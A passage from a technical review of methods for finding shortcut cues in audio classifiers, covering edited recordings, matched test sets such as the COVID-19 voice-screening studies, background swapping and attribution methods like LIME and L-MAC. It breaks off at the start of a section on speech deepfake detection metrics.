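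Edits that correct errors are even more informative, provided that the investigator predicts which direction will work. Damaging a recording might easily cause a wrong label but would rarely correct one. If a classifier mislabels slow cha chas but labels them correctly when they are sped up and not when they are slowed down, tempo or something closely tied to it is a much better explanation for the corrections than the strangeness of the edited audio. The corrections in the ballroom study fit this pattern, although Sturm found the direction by searching rather than predicting it.

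One can also train the classifier on edited recordings so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Kereliuk and colleagues found that this barely helped against their changes, raising one network's accuracy under attack only from 3% to 6%. Dettmer and colleagues had more success with their filters, though accuracy on unfiltered sound fell slightly. Their retrained classifiers must have used cues that survive filtering, so the original recordings must have contained such cues. But retraining produces a different classifier, so its results can't establish which cues the original one relied on.

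## Comparing errors on matched sets of recordings

To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue, an investigator can compare its errors on sets of unedited recordings, selected to differ in that cue but match in other respects. Editing the recordings instead always leaves some doubt about whether the classifier responded to the cue or to the strangeness of the edit.

### Labels against cues

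If a cue is either present or absent, every test recording falls into one of four cells. For a bird detector that may rely on wind, they are:

| | Wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird** | Wind and label agree | A shortcut causes misses |
| **No bird** | A shortcut causes false alarms | Wind and label agree |

Overall accuracy depends on how many recordings each cell holds, which is why the wind model could score 90% in the earlier example. To match the clips for wind, the investigator keeps equal numbers of bird clips and other clips within both the windy and the calm recordings, in this example 50 from each cell. On those 200 clips the wind model scores 50%, no better than guessing, while the bird model still scores about 90%.

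Accuracy can also drop because the matched clips are harder, for example if wind drowns out the birdsong. The two causes produce different errors. A classifier that treats wind as a sign of a bird labels windy clips "bird" more often, so those clips have more false alarms but fewer misses. If wind only makes birds harder to hear, windy clips should have more misses. The lung-sound classifier described earlier fits the shortcut pattern, with more false alarms but fewer misses among short sounds.

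### Shared artists and inaudible sound

Sturm's comparison of GTZAN with and without shared artists had a weakness. Keeping artists apart changes the training set as well as the test set, so the two accuracies come from systems that learned from different music. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, avoided this with a sampling method they call the regulated bootstrap. It works on each genre separately:

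1. Draw 100 excerpts at random from the genre's 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up more than once, so the training set has about 63 different excerpts. The remaining 37 or so form the test set.
2. Make a second, smaller test set by removing every excerpt whose artist also appears in the training set.
3. If fewer than 10 excerpts remain, pick artists at random until they account for at least 10 excerpts, keep those artists out of training, and draw again from the rest.

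Blues needed the third step in almost every draw, because a few artists made nearly all of its recordings, while disco needed it in about one draw in a thousand.

The researchers ran every trained system on both tests, so differences in training can't explain a difference in score. They made 40 splits and combined 12 sets of features with 8 learning methods, which gave 3,840 systems. They also tested each system on copies of the recordings with sound below 20 Hz removed, because the 2016 study had found that this inaudible sound was a cue. Each system therefore had four scores, one for each combination of with or without shared artists and with or without inaudible sound.

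Removing shared artists lowered the average score by 8.5 percentage points, to roughly 70% of its original value. Each score is a system's recall, the share of a genre's excerpts it labels correctly, averaged over the genres. Recall fell by more than half for blues and by less than 8% for metal. When Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues removed the same number of excerpts at random, about half of the scores stayed the same or rose, compared with 13% when they removed shared artists. The smaller size of the second test set therefore can't explain the drop.

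A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out, because the excerpts left in the second test may come from less typical artists, whose music is harder for any system to classify. Choosing the held-out artists at random reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A closer comparison would be to track each excerpt across the 40 splits and see whether systems misclassify it more often when its artist is missing from the training set.

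Filtering out the inaudible sound lowered the average score by 9.8 points. Systems with scattering features lost between 41% and 57% of their score, while systems with any other set of features lost no more than 4%. Hip hop lost only 5.5% of its recall and jazz lost 37%, which is the opposite of what one would expect if scores fell because the filter removed deep bass characteristic of some genres.

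Shared artists inflated most scores in a similar way and hardly changed the ranking of the methods, but inaudible sound changed the ranking a lot. A researcher who picked the top-scoring method on the original recordings could easily have picked one that depended on inaudible sound.

For the scattering systems, removing both confounds lowered the score by less than the sum of the two separate losses. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues conclude that the effects overlap, because recordings by the same artist tend to share recording conditions. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because two unrelated effects can produce the same result. Suppose a system scores 60%, and removing shared artists multiplies its score by 0.7 while filtering independently multiplies it by 0.5. The separate losses are 18 and 30 points, or 48 in total, but doing both leaves 21%, a loss of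 39 points.

### Recruitment and COVID-19

During the pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from voices and coughs. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 such papers by July 2022 in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, and 44 of them reported a performance score above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study for the UK government, with recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Participants read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed. The classifiers did best on the sentence, so the figures below are for speech.

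The confound came from recruitment. Many participants came through the national testing service, and most people used that service because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and these were more often uninfected. The combined group looked like this:

| Share of all participants | Symptoms | No symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| **Infected** | 33.4% | 1.3% |
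| **Not infected** | 17.5% | 47.8% |

The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen infected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers divided the participants at random into training and test sets, the classifier's AUC was 0.846, while asking people whether they had symptoms would have given 0.85.

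The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. They matched each infected person with an uninfected person of the same gender, age band and recruitment channel who had given the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all. The AUC on this set was 0.619, down from 0.846, but part of that fall is due to a change of training set. The classifier that scored 0.619 had scored 0.800 on an unmatched test, so a fairer estimate of the drop is 0.18, which is still more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

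They also built a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people.

| Test set | AUC of asking about symptoms | AUC of the audio classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The striking agreement in the top two rows doesn't prove that the classifier relied on symptoms, because the wind model and the bird model also had equal scores. The matched set is better evidence, because the symptom question is useless there and the classifier also loses most of its ability.

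The two explanations of the classifier's behaviour predict different errors. If it responds to symptoms, it should miss infected people who feel well and flag uninfected people who have a cold or asthma. If it responds to some other effect of the infection on the voice, it should be no more likely to flag an uninfected person with a cold than a healthy one. Misses are less informative than false alarms because an infection may change the voice less in people without symptoms, in which case both explanations predict misses among them.

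The most useful group is therefore the 17.5% of participants who had symptoms but no infection. In the matched set, 93% of both infected and uninfected participants had symptoms, so the test mostly compared this group with infected people who reported the same symptoms. The classifier could barely tell them apart, which favours the first reading. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (2024) describes the recordings and mentions linked influenza test results for 27.2% of participants. These results could be used to check whether the classifier flags people with flu.

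Symptoms are a real but partial cue to infection, because COVID-19 causes coughs. Recruitment made the cue look far more reliable than it is. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 in the study, compared with 0.15 in a simulated general population in which 2% of people were infected. A classifier that detects symptoms might still be useful if people couldn't be asked about them, but they usually can be. In the simulated population, a model based on a questionnaire had an AUC of 0.757, against 0.733 for the audio classifier. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.787, so the audio added a little.

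The remaining 0.62 could reflect a real effect of the infection or a confound that the matching left out, such as fatigue, fever or the room in which people made the recording. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove anything unique to COVID-19. A simpler classifier's AUC then fell from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers take the part above 0.50 as a sign of unmeasured confounds. But if the infection makes voices slightly hoarser, the most similar uninfected people will be hoarse too, and some of the real effect will remain after the replacement. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

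### Missing cells and failed matches

Matching works only if every cell has enough recordings. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) balanced age and gender in two public collections of coughs, Coswara and COUGHVID. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on Coswara, but classifiers trained on one collection and tested on the other scored between 0.43 and 0.68. The researchers didn't balance symptoms. They used only healthy people as the uninfected group and left out 3,873 COUGHVID recordings labeled "symptomatic". This removed the cell of uninfected people with symptoms, which could have shown whether the classifiers detected COVID-19 or illness in general.

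Some datasets lack the recordings needed for a matched comparison. ICBHI is a public collection of lung sounds from 126 patients, recorded with four devices. According to *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026), 122 of the patients have recordings from only one device, and a single device accounts for over 80% of the crackle labels. A classifier could learn to recognise that device instead of crackles, and almost no patients have recordings from different devices that could be compared to check for this.

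Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) had better data for this purpose in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*. In a collection of coughs from Zambia, a recorder and three phones had often captured the same people at the same time, so the people and their coughs were matched by design. Classifiers trained on one device generally did worse on the others, which must be due to the devices. When tested on the recorder, classifiers trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.655 to 0.725, and training on all three phones gave 0.732.

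The same study found a shortcut in a tuberculosis dataset from seven countries, in which the choice of phone differed by country. The model's average score rose with a country's share of tuberculosis cases, almost as steeply among people without the disease as among those with it, so an uninfected person in a country with many cases would probably get a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data by location and device as well as disease, and changed several other parts of the system, the slope fell by almost three quarters, but it's impossible to tell how much of this came from the balancing.

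A dataset's description can also make groups look matched when they aren't. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, examined voice recordings from people with and without COPD, a chronic lung disease that becomes more common with age. The dataset's original publication reported average ages of 72.04 and 72.13 for the two groups. When each person is counted once, however, the patients were on average almost eight years older than the people without COPD. The published averages probably counted each recording separately, and one healthy 80-year-old had contributed 306 of the 1,246 recordings.

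Kafentzis and Arvaniti repeatedly drew about 24 pairs of people whose ages were within two years of each other. They also measured how well age alone could identify the patients in these pairs, which is a good way to check the matching. Age had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while a model based on the voice had 0.717. The voice therefore seems to carry some signal other than age, though that signal could still come from recording conditions. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the voice model's AUC is also wide, from 0.55 to 0.86.

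### Swapping the background

Researchers can also create recordings to fill an empty cell. Many sounds tend to occur together, as applause and laughter do in AudioSet, so the rarer combinations are hard to collect. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) produced such combinations by mixing sounds from five existing collections.

Two annotators paired each target class, such as coughing, with four unrelated backgrounds, such as church bells or a siren. Software cut or padded every sound to five seconds and made the background 8 decibels quieter than the target. The annotators then rejected mixtures in which the background was inaudible, too loud or too similar to the target, or in which they heard some other sound. They kept 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures.

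SpurAudio tests few-shot classifiers, which learn new classes from a few examples. In each trial, the classifier gets one or five labelled examples of each of several classes, then labels ten new recordings of each class. In the matched trials, the new recordings of a class have the same backgrounds as its examples. In the re-paired trials, they have backgrounds that may also accompany other classes. If the examples of coughing had church bells in the background and those of a pig had a siren, a new cough might have the siren.

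The researchers tried 26 few-shot methods on a small network and 19 on a larger one. Some methods retrain the last layer on the examples, while others compare each new recording with the examples directly. With five examples per class, every method lost accuracy in the re-paired trials, by 1 to 13 percentage points on the small network. The losses were generally smaller with one example per class, and three methods did slightly better on re-paired trials, but chance could explain those gains. More examples may make the problem worse because a background that recurs in several of them looks like part of the class.

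They also tested 11 methods on features from large pretrained models. The table gives the accuracy of two methods with five examples per class. The prototype method averages the features of each class's examples and gives a new recording the label of the nearest average. Proto-LP processes all the new recordings together and spreads labels between similar ones.

| Source of features | Prototype, matched | Prototype, re-paired | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, re-paired |
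|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Conv64) | 71.9% | 61.2% | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| Larger network (ResNet12) | 79.3% | 68.9% | 60.8% | 57.7% |
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

The four large models made far fewer errors overall, but re-pairing the backgrounds still roughly tripled the prototype method's error rate with each one. The accuracy of the worst combination of model and method fell from 93.6% to 75.0%. Proto-LP lost only 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with the large models, but it made few errors to begin with, so its error rate still rose by about 70% to 110%. It also needs a batch of new recordings at once, so it wouldn't suit a device that has to label each sound as it arrives.

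Abu Ayoub and colleagues offer an explanation for these differences. A recording's features can be pictured as an arrow, and they found that backgrounds mostly change its length, not its direction, so methods that compare only directions should be less affected. Some of their results don't fit this explanation. Baseline++ compares only directions, yet with each of the four large models it lost at least as much accuracy as the ordinary version, Baseline.

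A drop in accuracy might again mean only that the re-paired recordings are harder, for example if a siren masks a cough more than church bells do. To check, the researchers kept the backgrounds in the labelled examples but removed them from the new recordings. If backgrounds were only a nuisance, accuracy should have been at least as high as in the matched trials. It was lower, though still higher than in the re-paired trials, which suggests that familiar backgrounds helped the classifiers and wrong ones misled them. The comparison is imperfect because a recording with no background also differs from all the examples. But accuracy fell further when every background from one class's examples also appeared in the new recordings of all the other classes, as expected if backgrounds act as cues.

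The level difference in the artificial mixes is fairly realistic, since 8 decibels is close to the average difference between foreground and background in noisy everyday settings. But the target and background come from different rooms and microphones, and ordinary collections rarely tie classes to backgrounds so strictly. With only a few examples, a classifier also has little basis for treating the cough as the target rather than the church bells. The size of the drop therefore measures how easily few-shot methods learn to rely on a background when the examples pair it with a class. It can't be used to estimate how much a classifier trained on thousands of varied recordings relies on background.

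Looking at which wrong labels the classifier gives would be a more direct test. If it relies on the siren as a cue, it should usually mislabel a cough over a siren as "pig", the class whose examples had sirens. If the siren only masks the cough, the wrong labels should be spread over the other classes, or go to whichever class sounds most like a muffled cough.

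## Locating the part of a recording behind a decision

Editing recordings and matching test sets only work if the investigator already suspects a cue. Attribution can suggest one by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. If a classifier labels an engine recording "bird", attribution can identify the half second that raised the classifier's score for "bird".

When a classifier mislabels a clip, the score to explain is usually the one for the wrong label. Explaining the score for the correct label, such as "engine", would instead help explain why the classifier failed to recognise the engine.

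### Masking pieces of a clip

Many attribution methods need no access to the inside of the classifier. They change the recording many times and record how the output responds. The best known is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which researchers first developed for text and images. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared several versions for sound. They all follow the same steps:

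1. Divide the clip into segments of 100 milliseconds.
2. Make a copy and mask a random 20% to 40% of its segments with silence or noise.
3. Run the classifier on the copy and record its score for the chosen label as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the label.
4. Repeat until there are about 3,000 copies.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the score from the list of segments that were left in.
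6. Use the simple model to work out how important each segment was.

The simple model is often linear:

score ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if segment i is present and 0 if it is masked, and the weight wᵢ is the segment's attribution.

Suppose the engine recording contains two squeaks, A and B, and either one is enough for the label "bird". The score is 3 if at least one squeak is present and −1 if both are masked. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit gives each squeak a weight of 2:

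| Squeak A | Squeak B | Classifier's score | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 3 | 4 |
| present | masked | 3 | 2 |
| masked | present | 3 | 2 |
| masked | masked | −1 | 0 |

The method masks many segments at once because masking one squeak at a time would have suggested that neither mattered. The linear model finds both squeaks, but all four of its predictions are wrong because it can't express "A or B". A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can express this rule.

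Bolaños and colleagues tested these methods on classifiers for tasks where they knew which part of the clip should matter, such as detecting the word "little", detecting speech, music or dogs, and counting kick drums. They measured how often a segment inside the event got a higher importance than one outside it. Random forests did best on every task, and for "little" every method was almost perfect. The drum results were weaker until the researchers treated only the first quarter of a second of each kick as the event, since the rest of a drum hit is nearly silent.

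The tests included only clips that the classifiers had labelled correctly, because a classifier that makes a mistake may be responding to something outside the event. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the near-perfect results therefore don't cover misclassified clips.

### Coughs in happy speech

In the same study, the researchers planted a shortcut in a collection of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in every utterance labelled "happy". They then trained a classifier to recognise four emotions. Without the coughs, a randomly chosen happy utterance scored higher for "happy" than a randomly chosen utterance with a different label 76.1% of the time. The coughs raised this to 94.3%.

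The random forest method located the coughs well. On average, a segment with a cough got a higher importance than a segment without one 92% of the time. In one utterance, the attribution for a classifier trained on the original speech peaked at the word "great", with smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The attribution for the classifier trained with coughs peaked at the cough.

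This case is close to ideal for the method because a cough is short, distinct and easy to recognise, and in this dataset it occurred in every happy utterance. If the happy utterances had been recorded with a different microphone, the cue would have been present in every segment, and a curve over time could not have isolated it. Some versions of LIME mask frequency bands or blocks of time and frequency instead, which would help if the microphone affected only certain frequencies.

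### Explanations one can listen to

A highlighted stretch of time may contain several sounds at once. Highlighting parts of a spectrogram is more precise, but few people can tell what a patch of one sounds like. Some methods therefore produce a filtered recording that contains only the sound that seems to have influenced the decision.

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, describe one such method, L2I. It relies on non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two tables, X ≈ WH. Each column of W is a spectral pattern, such as the frequencies of a particular whistle, and the matching row of H gives the strength of that pattern at each moment. L2I works as follows:

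1. Learn a fixed set of patterns from the training recordings (100 patterns for the ESC-50 collection of environmental sounds).
2. Train a second network to estimate the strength of each pattern from the classifier's internal layers. The strengths have to reproduce the recording and also predict the classifier's output.
3. Multiply each pattern's average strength by its weight for the chosen class, and divide by the largest result to get its relevance.
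4. Filter the recording so that only the patterns above a relevance threshold remain.

For example, three patterns might have strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2, 0.4 and −1 for "car horn". The products are 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and dividing them by the largest gives relevances of 1, 0.125 and −0.125. With a threshold of 0.1, the first two patterns stay in the recording.

Parekh and colleagues tried L2I on an ESC-50 clip of a crying baby that the classifier had labelled "car horn". The explanation, a filtered version of the recording, sounded like a car horn. When they mixed a barking dog with a crying baby, the classifier labelled the mix "dog", and the explanation was almost entirely the dog, with a faint trace of the baby near the end. They also added equally strong white noise to a recording of a rooster's crow. The classifier still labelled it "rooster", and the explanation was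 mostly the crow.

In the car-horn example, the explanation may sound like a horn because of how it was extracted, rather than because part of the cry resembles one. The second network learned to associate certain patterns with the label "car horn", and filtering almost any sound through them might produce something horn-like. A useful control would be to extract a "car horn" explanation from recordings of crying babies that the classifier labelled correctly. If those explanations sounded just as much like horns, the example would reveal little about the error.

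The second network is also an imperfect stand-in for the classifier. Its top choice matched the classifier's label for only 65.7% of the ESC-50 test clips, so about a third of the explanations came from a network that would have chosen a different label. Removing the relevant patterns lowered the probability of the label by a median of 0.11 at the most inclusive threshold, while removing randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect. L2I therefore found sound that affected the label, but usually not all the sound the label depended on.

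L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced two years later, builds a removal test into its training. A second network produces a mask M, a grid of values that selects parts of the spectrogram X. Training minimises

λ₁ · L(M ⊙ X) − λ₂ · L((1 − M) ⊙ X) + R(M)

L is the logarithmic loss, which is small when the classifier gives the original label a high probability, and ⊙ multiplies the grids cell by cell. The first term rewards masks whose selected sound keeps the label, and the second rewards masks whose remaining sound does not. R penalises large masks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The original label is the one the classifier gave, even if it was wrong, so the method can be used on errors.

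On mixtures of two ESC-50 clips, the classifier gave the sound selected by L-MAC the original label 81% of the time when it heard that sound alone, compared with 35% for L2I. On clips with added background noise, the figures were 42% and 15%. L-MAC has an advantage here because it is trained to optimize exactly what the test measures. A mask could also succeed by producing an odd sound that happens to get the original label.

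Paissan and colleagues ran one check that is useful for any attribution method. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and recomputed the explanations. L-MAC's masks changed, but the maps from GradCAM, a common method that uses a network's internal gradients, stayed practically the same. A map that doesn't change when the classifier loses everything it has learned can't be good evidence of what it learned. The check is fairly easy for L-MAC to pass, though, because its mask network takes its input from the classifier's layers, and the random weights scramble that input.

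Listeners' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. Fifteen people rated explanations from L-MAC and L2I by how well they matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class, and they preferred L-MAC. An accurate explanation of the cough classifier would do badly by that standard, since people don't associate a cough with "happy". Making explanations sound better can also make them less faithful to the classifier. Extra training for sound quality raised L-MAC's average rating from 64.0 to 66.7 out of 100, but the share of mixtures that kept their label fell from 81% to 70%. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) later improved the sound quality in *LMAC-TD* by generating the waveform directly, and reported no loss of faithfulness.

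### From single clips to a whole class

Each explanation covers only one clip, so an investigator looking for a shortcut has to notice that the same unrelated sound turns up in many explanations. This could take hours of listening. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) automated this step in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*.

The researchers chose five classes from AudioSet and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. The two sounds occurred together naturally in these recordings, unlike in the artificial mixtures in SpurAudio. For each pair, the researchers trained two classifiers to tell the five classes apart. One learned the target class only from clips with the paired sound, and the other only from clips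 without it. Both used the same clips of the other four classes, none of which contained the paired sound.

The table gives each classifier's recall, which here means the average of the share of target clips that received the target label and the share of other clips that did not.

| Target and paired sound | Trained with pair, tested with | Trained with pair, tested without | Trained without pair, tested with | Trained without pair, tested without |
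|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The liquid classifier's average recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the test clips had no female speech. Liquid clips make up half of that average, and the clips from the other four classes were the same in both tests, so the share of liquid clips the classifier recognised must have dropped by about 54 percentage points. The drops for birds, cars and applause were also significant, so Bolaños and colleagues counted all four as learned shortcuts. Recall for dogs did not drop when the clock was absent.

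Scores from the classifiers trained without the paired sound help show whether the two sets of test clips were equally hard. For liquids, that classifier scored 0.829 on both sets, so they were equally hard. For birds, the classifier that had never trained on bird clips with wind scored 0.083 higher on them, so nearly half of the 0.176 drop may be due to easier clips. For applause, clips with laughter were harder for the classifier trained without them, so the shortcut is probably stronger than the drop of 0.075 suggests.

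All of these numbers are rough because each class had only about 50 test clips, a tenth of its 500. The 95% intervals mostly extend 0.04 to 0.07 on either side.

To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers computed attributions with the random forest method and silenced everything except the most important tenth of each clip. Six audio-language models described what remained. For each of these models, a text model then merged the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts, looking for sounds that recurred in the class and were absent from other classes. A concept counted if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

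This procedure identified three of the four shortcuts. It reported "laughter" for applause and "male speech" for cars, each with five of the six models in agreement, and "speaking" for liquids, with four in agreement. For birds, it reported only "continuous sound" instead of wind, so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify the sound. One model, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, but the others outvoted it. For dogs, the output didn't include a clock.

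The concepts for the other classifiers show how the procedure can mislead. For applause without laughter, four models supported "beep" and only three supported "applause". Half of the 30 clips had music-related tags, and Bolaños and colleagues think that music cut off abruptly sounds like a beep. They regard such concepts as a strength because these might reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. But if their explanation is right, silencing the rest of the clip created a beep that wasn't in the original recording. Agreement between models can't catch this mistake, since they all received the same edited audio. The six models are also less independent than they seem, because three belong to the Flamingo family and two to the Qwen family.

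The three successes also call for caution because laughter and applause often overlap in time. A segment that matters because of the applause may contain laughter too, and a model describing it would mention both. Bolaños and colleagues point out that laughter didn't appear among the concepts for the classifier trained without it, but the clips behind those concepts seem to have contained no laughter. A more informative test would be to run that classifier on clips with laughter and see whether the procedure still reports "laughter". The recall figures are currently the better evidence for the shortcuts, but the concepts are a promising way to get a first guess when nobody knows which sound to leave out.

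### Testing explanations on errors with a known cause

An explanation that looks reasonable may still be wrong, and for most errors nobody knows the true cause. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by causing the errors themselves. They used a network that detects singing in music, divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks, five in time by four in frequency, and used LIME to score each block.

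They first drew shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network detected singing. In the examples they show, LIME highlighted the drawings. They then made much subtler changes, calculated to reverse the network's answer. To test LIME's explanation of each error, they added to the original excerpt only the parts of the change that fell in LIME's top three blocks. If those blocks were responsible, this should have caused the error again, but it did so in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of change and the direction of the error.

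They also selected excerpts where changing a single block was enough to reverse the classifier's answer. LIME ranked that block first less than half the time. This was better than the 5% expected from picking a block at random, but an investigator who trusted LIME's first choice would usually have been misled. LIME's own quality measure, which is based on how well its linear model fits the classifier's scores, was hardly any higher for the right explanations than for the wrong ones.

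These results are a slightly unfair test of LIME, because the block that reversed the answer need not be the one that contributed most to the score. The network reports singing when the score is above 0.51. Suppose the instruments in the unchanged blocks already produce 0.45 and the altered block adds 0.10. The alteration caused the error, but a LIME ranking that placed some of the instruments higher would be correct. Someone studying an error usually wants to know what moved the score past the threshold, while LIME estimates what contributed to the score as a whole.

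The poor results here are compatible with the nearly perfect ones for the word "little". Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME can't reliably find the responsible parts unless they are rather obvious, and a spoken word or an added cough is obvious. Subtle cues, such as the inaudible sound in GTZAN, are harder to find, and harder for a listener to recognise when LIME does find them.

A correct explanation can also be incomplete. Kelly and Chockler (2026) point out in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* that one recording probably contains several separate sets of frequencies that are each enough to produce the label, like the two squeaks in the engine recording. For each of five genre classifiers, they used their tool FreqReX to extract one such set per recording, then played it to the other four. The others gave it the same label only about 26% of the time, although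 all five classifiers were 82% to 91% accurate. Kelly and Chockler argue that classifiers relying on real musical cues would agree more often. They may be right, but a sparse set of frequencies is also an unfamiliar sound, and classifiers may respond differently to unfamiliar sounds even if they rely on the same cues in ordinary music.

Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied three detectors of AI-generated songs and found that slight changes to a recording can substantially alter the attribution map without changing the label. By standard measures of audio quality, the changes were hard to hear. Whoever supplies the recordings could therefore deceive anyone who checks a detector by looking at such maps. The original and altered maps could still both be accurate, because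 if a recording contains several sufficient cues, a small change might shift the classifier from one to another. But the map alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

### Removing the highlighted part

Researchers can respond to these doubts by treating an attribution as a hypothesis and removing the highlighted part to test it. They often do this systematically. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring parts first and measure how quickly the output deteriorates. In an insertion test, they start from a masked recording and add those parts back. *Listening with Attention* (2026) uses both tests on speech recognition and presents the results as support for its explanations, but not as proof that the highlighted parts are sufficient.

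Like other edits, removal needs a control. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, provide a good example. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits directly from the waveform and used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so a unit with a relevance of 6 and contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 4.5 and 1.5. The network's accuracy was 92.5%. Setting 1% of the waveform's values to zero had the following effect:

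| Values set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 1% | 92% |
| Loudest 1% | 85% |
| Most relevant 1% | 77% |

Removing the values that the attribution marks as relevant has a much larger effect than removing random values. Removing the loudest values, which requires no attribution, produces nearly half of that difference. The remaining 8 percentage points are the better measure of what the attribution added.

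Removal has its own weaknesses. In their 2025 benchmark, Bolaños and colleagues found that removal scores disagreed with the known locations of events. For kick drums, a version of the SHAP method ranked best by removal and worst by location. An explanation may score well on removal because the gaps themselves disturb the classifier. A correct explanation may also score badly, for example when a recording has two squeaks and only one is removed.

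Methods like LIME find important segments by silencing parts of the recording, so silencing those segments again to check the result mostly repeats the original measurement. A more independent check would replace each segment with something else, such as ordinary background from another part of the same recording.

When a clip is misclassified, removing the part that caused the error should also correct the label. If a squeak made the classifier label an engine "bird", removing the squeak should change the label to "engine". The investigator can then add the squeak to other engine recordings and count how many labels change to "bird". This helps to distinguish the effect of the squeak from that of anything else in the highlighted segment.

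In another experiment, Becker and colleagues altered a suspected cue instead of removing it. A second network classified speakers as male or female from spectrograms with 95.9% accuracy, and the relevance was concentrated at low frequencies. This suggested that the network relied on the pitch of the voice and its lowest overtones. To test this, the researchers stretched or compressed the frequency axis so that male voices had roughly the pitch of female ones, and the reverse. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, which means the network labelled about four out of five recordings as the opposite gender. General damage to the recordings would have pushed accuracy toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The edit also moved the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women too, so pitch may not have been the only cue.

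## Speech deepfake detectors: silence, compression and confident errors

A speech deepfake detector classifies a recording as a real person's voice or computer-generated speech. Fakes usually come from text-to-speech systems, which read out written text, or from voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like someone else's. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, points out that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. Researchers have trimmed, padded and masked recordings to find out what detectors respond to, and found that some of their correct answers depended little on the voice.

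### Two kinds of error

A detector gives each recording a score. Conventions vary, but here a higher score means the recording is more likely to be fake, and the detector labels everything above a threshold "fake". A false acceptance is a fake labeled "genuine", and a false rejection is a genuine recording labeled "fake". The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes that the detector accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings that it rejects.

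Raising the threshold lets more fakes through but rejects fewer genuine recordings. Suppose a low threshold gives 1% false acceptances and 12% false rejections, and a high one gives 9% and 2%. At some threshold in between, the two rates are equal, perhaps at 4%. This shared rate is the equal error rate (EER), the most common measure in this field. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EER depends only on the order of the scores. If every score drops by 5, the threshold that balances the two error rates also drops by 5, and the EER stays the same. But a detector in use has a fixed threshold, so the same drop could make it accept nearly every fake.

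A detection cost can measure performance at a fixed threshold. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, use this one:

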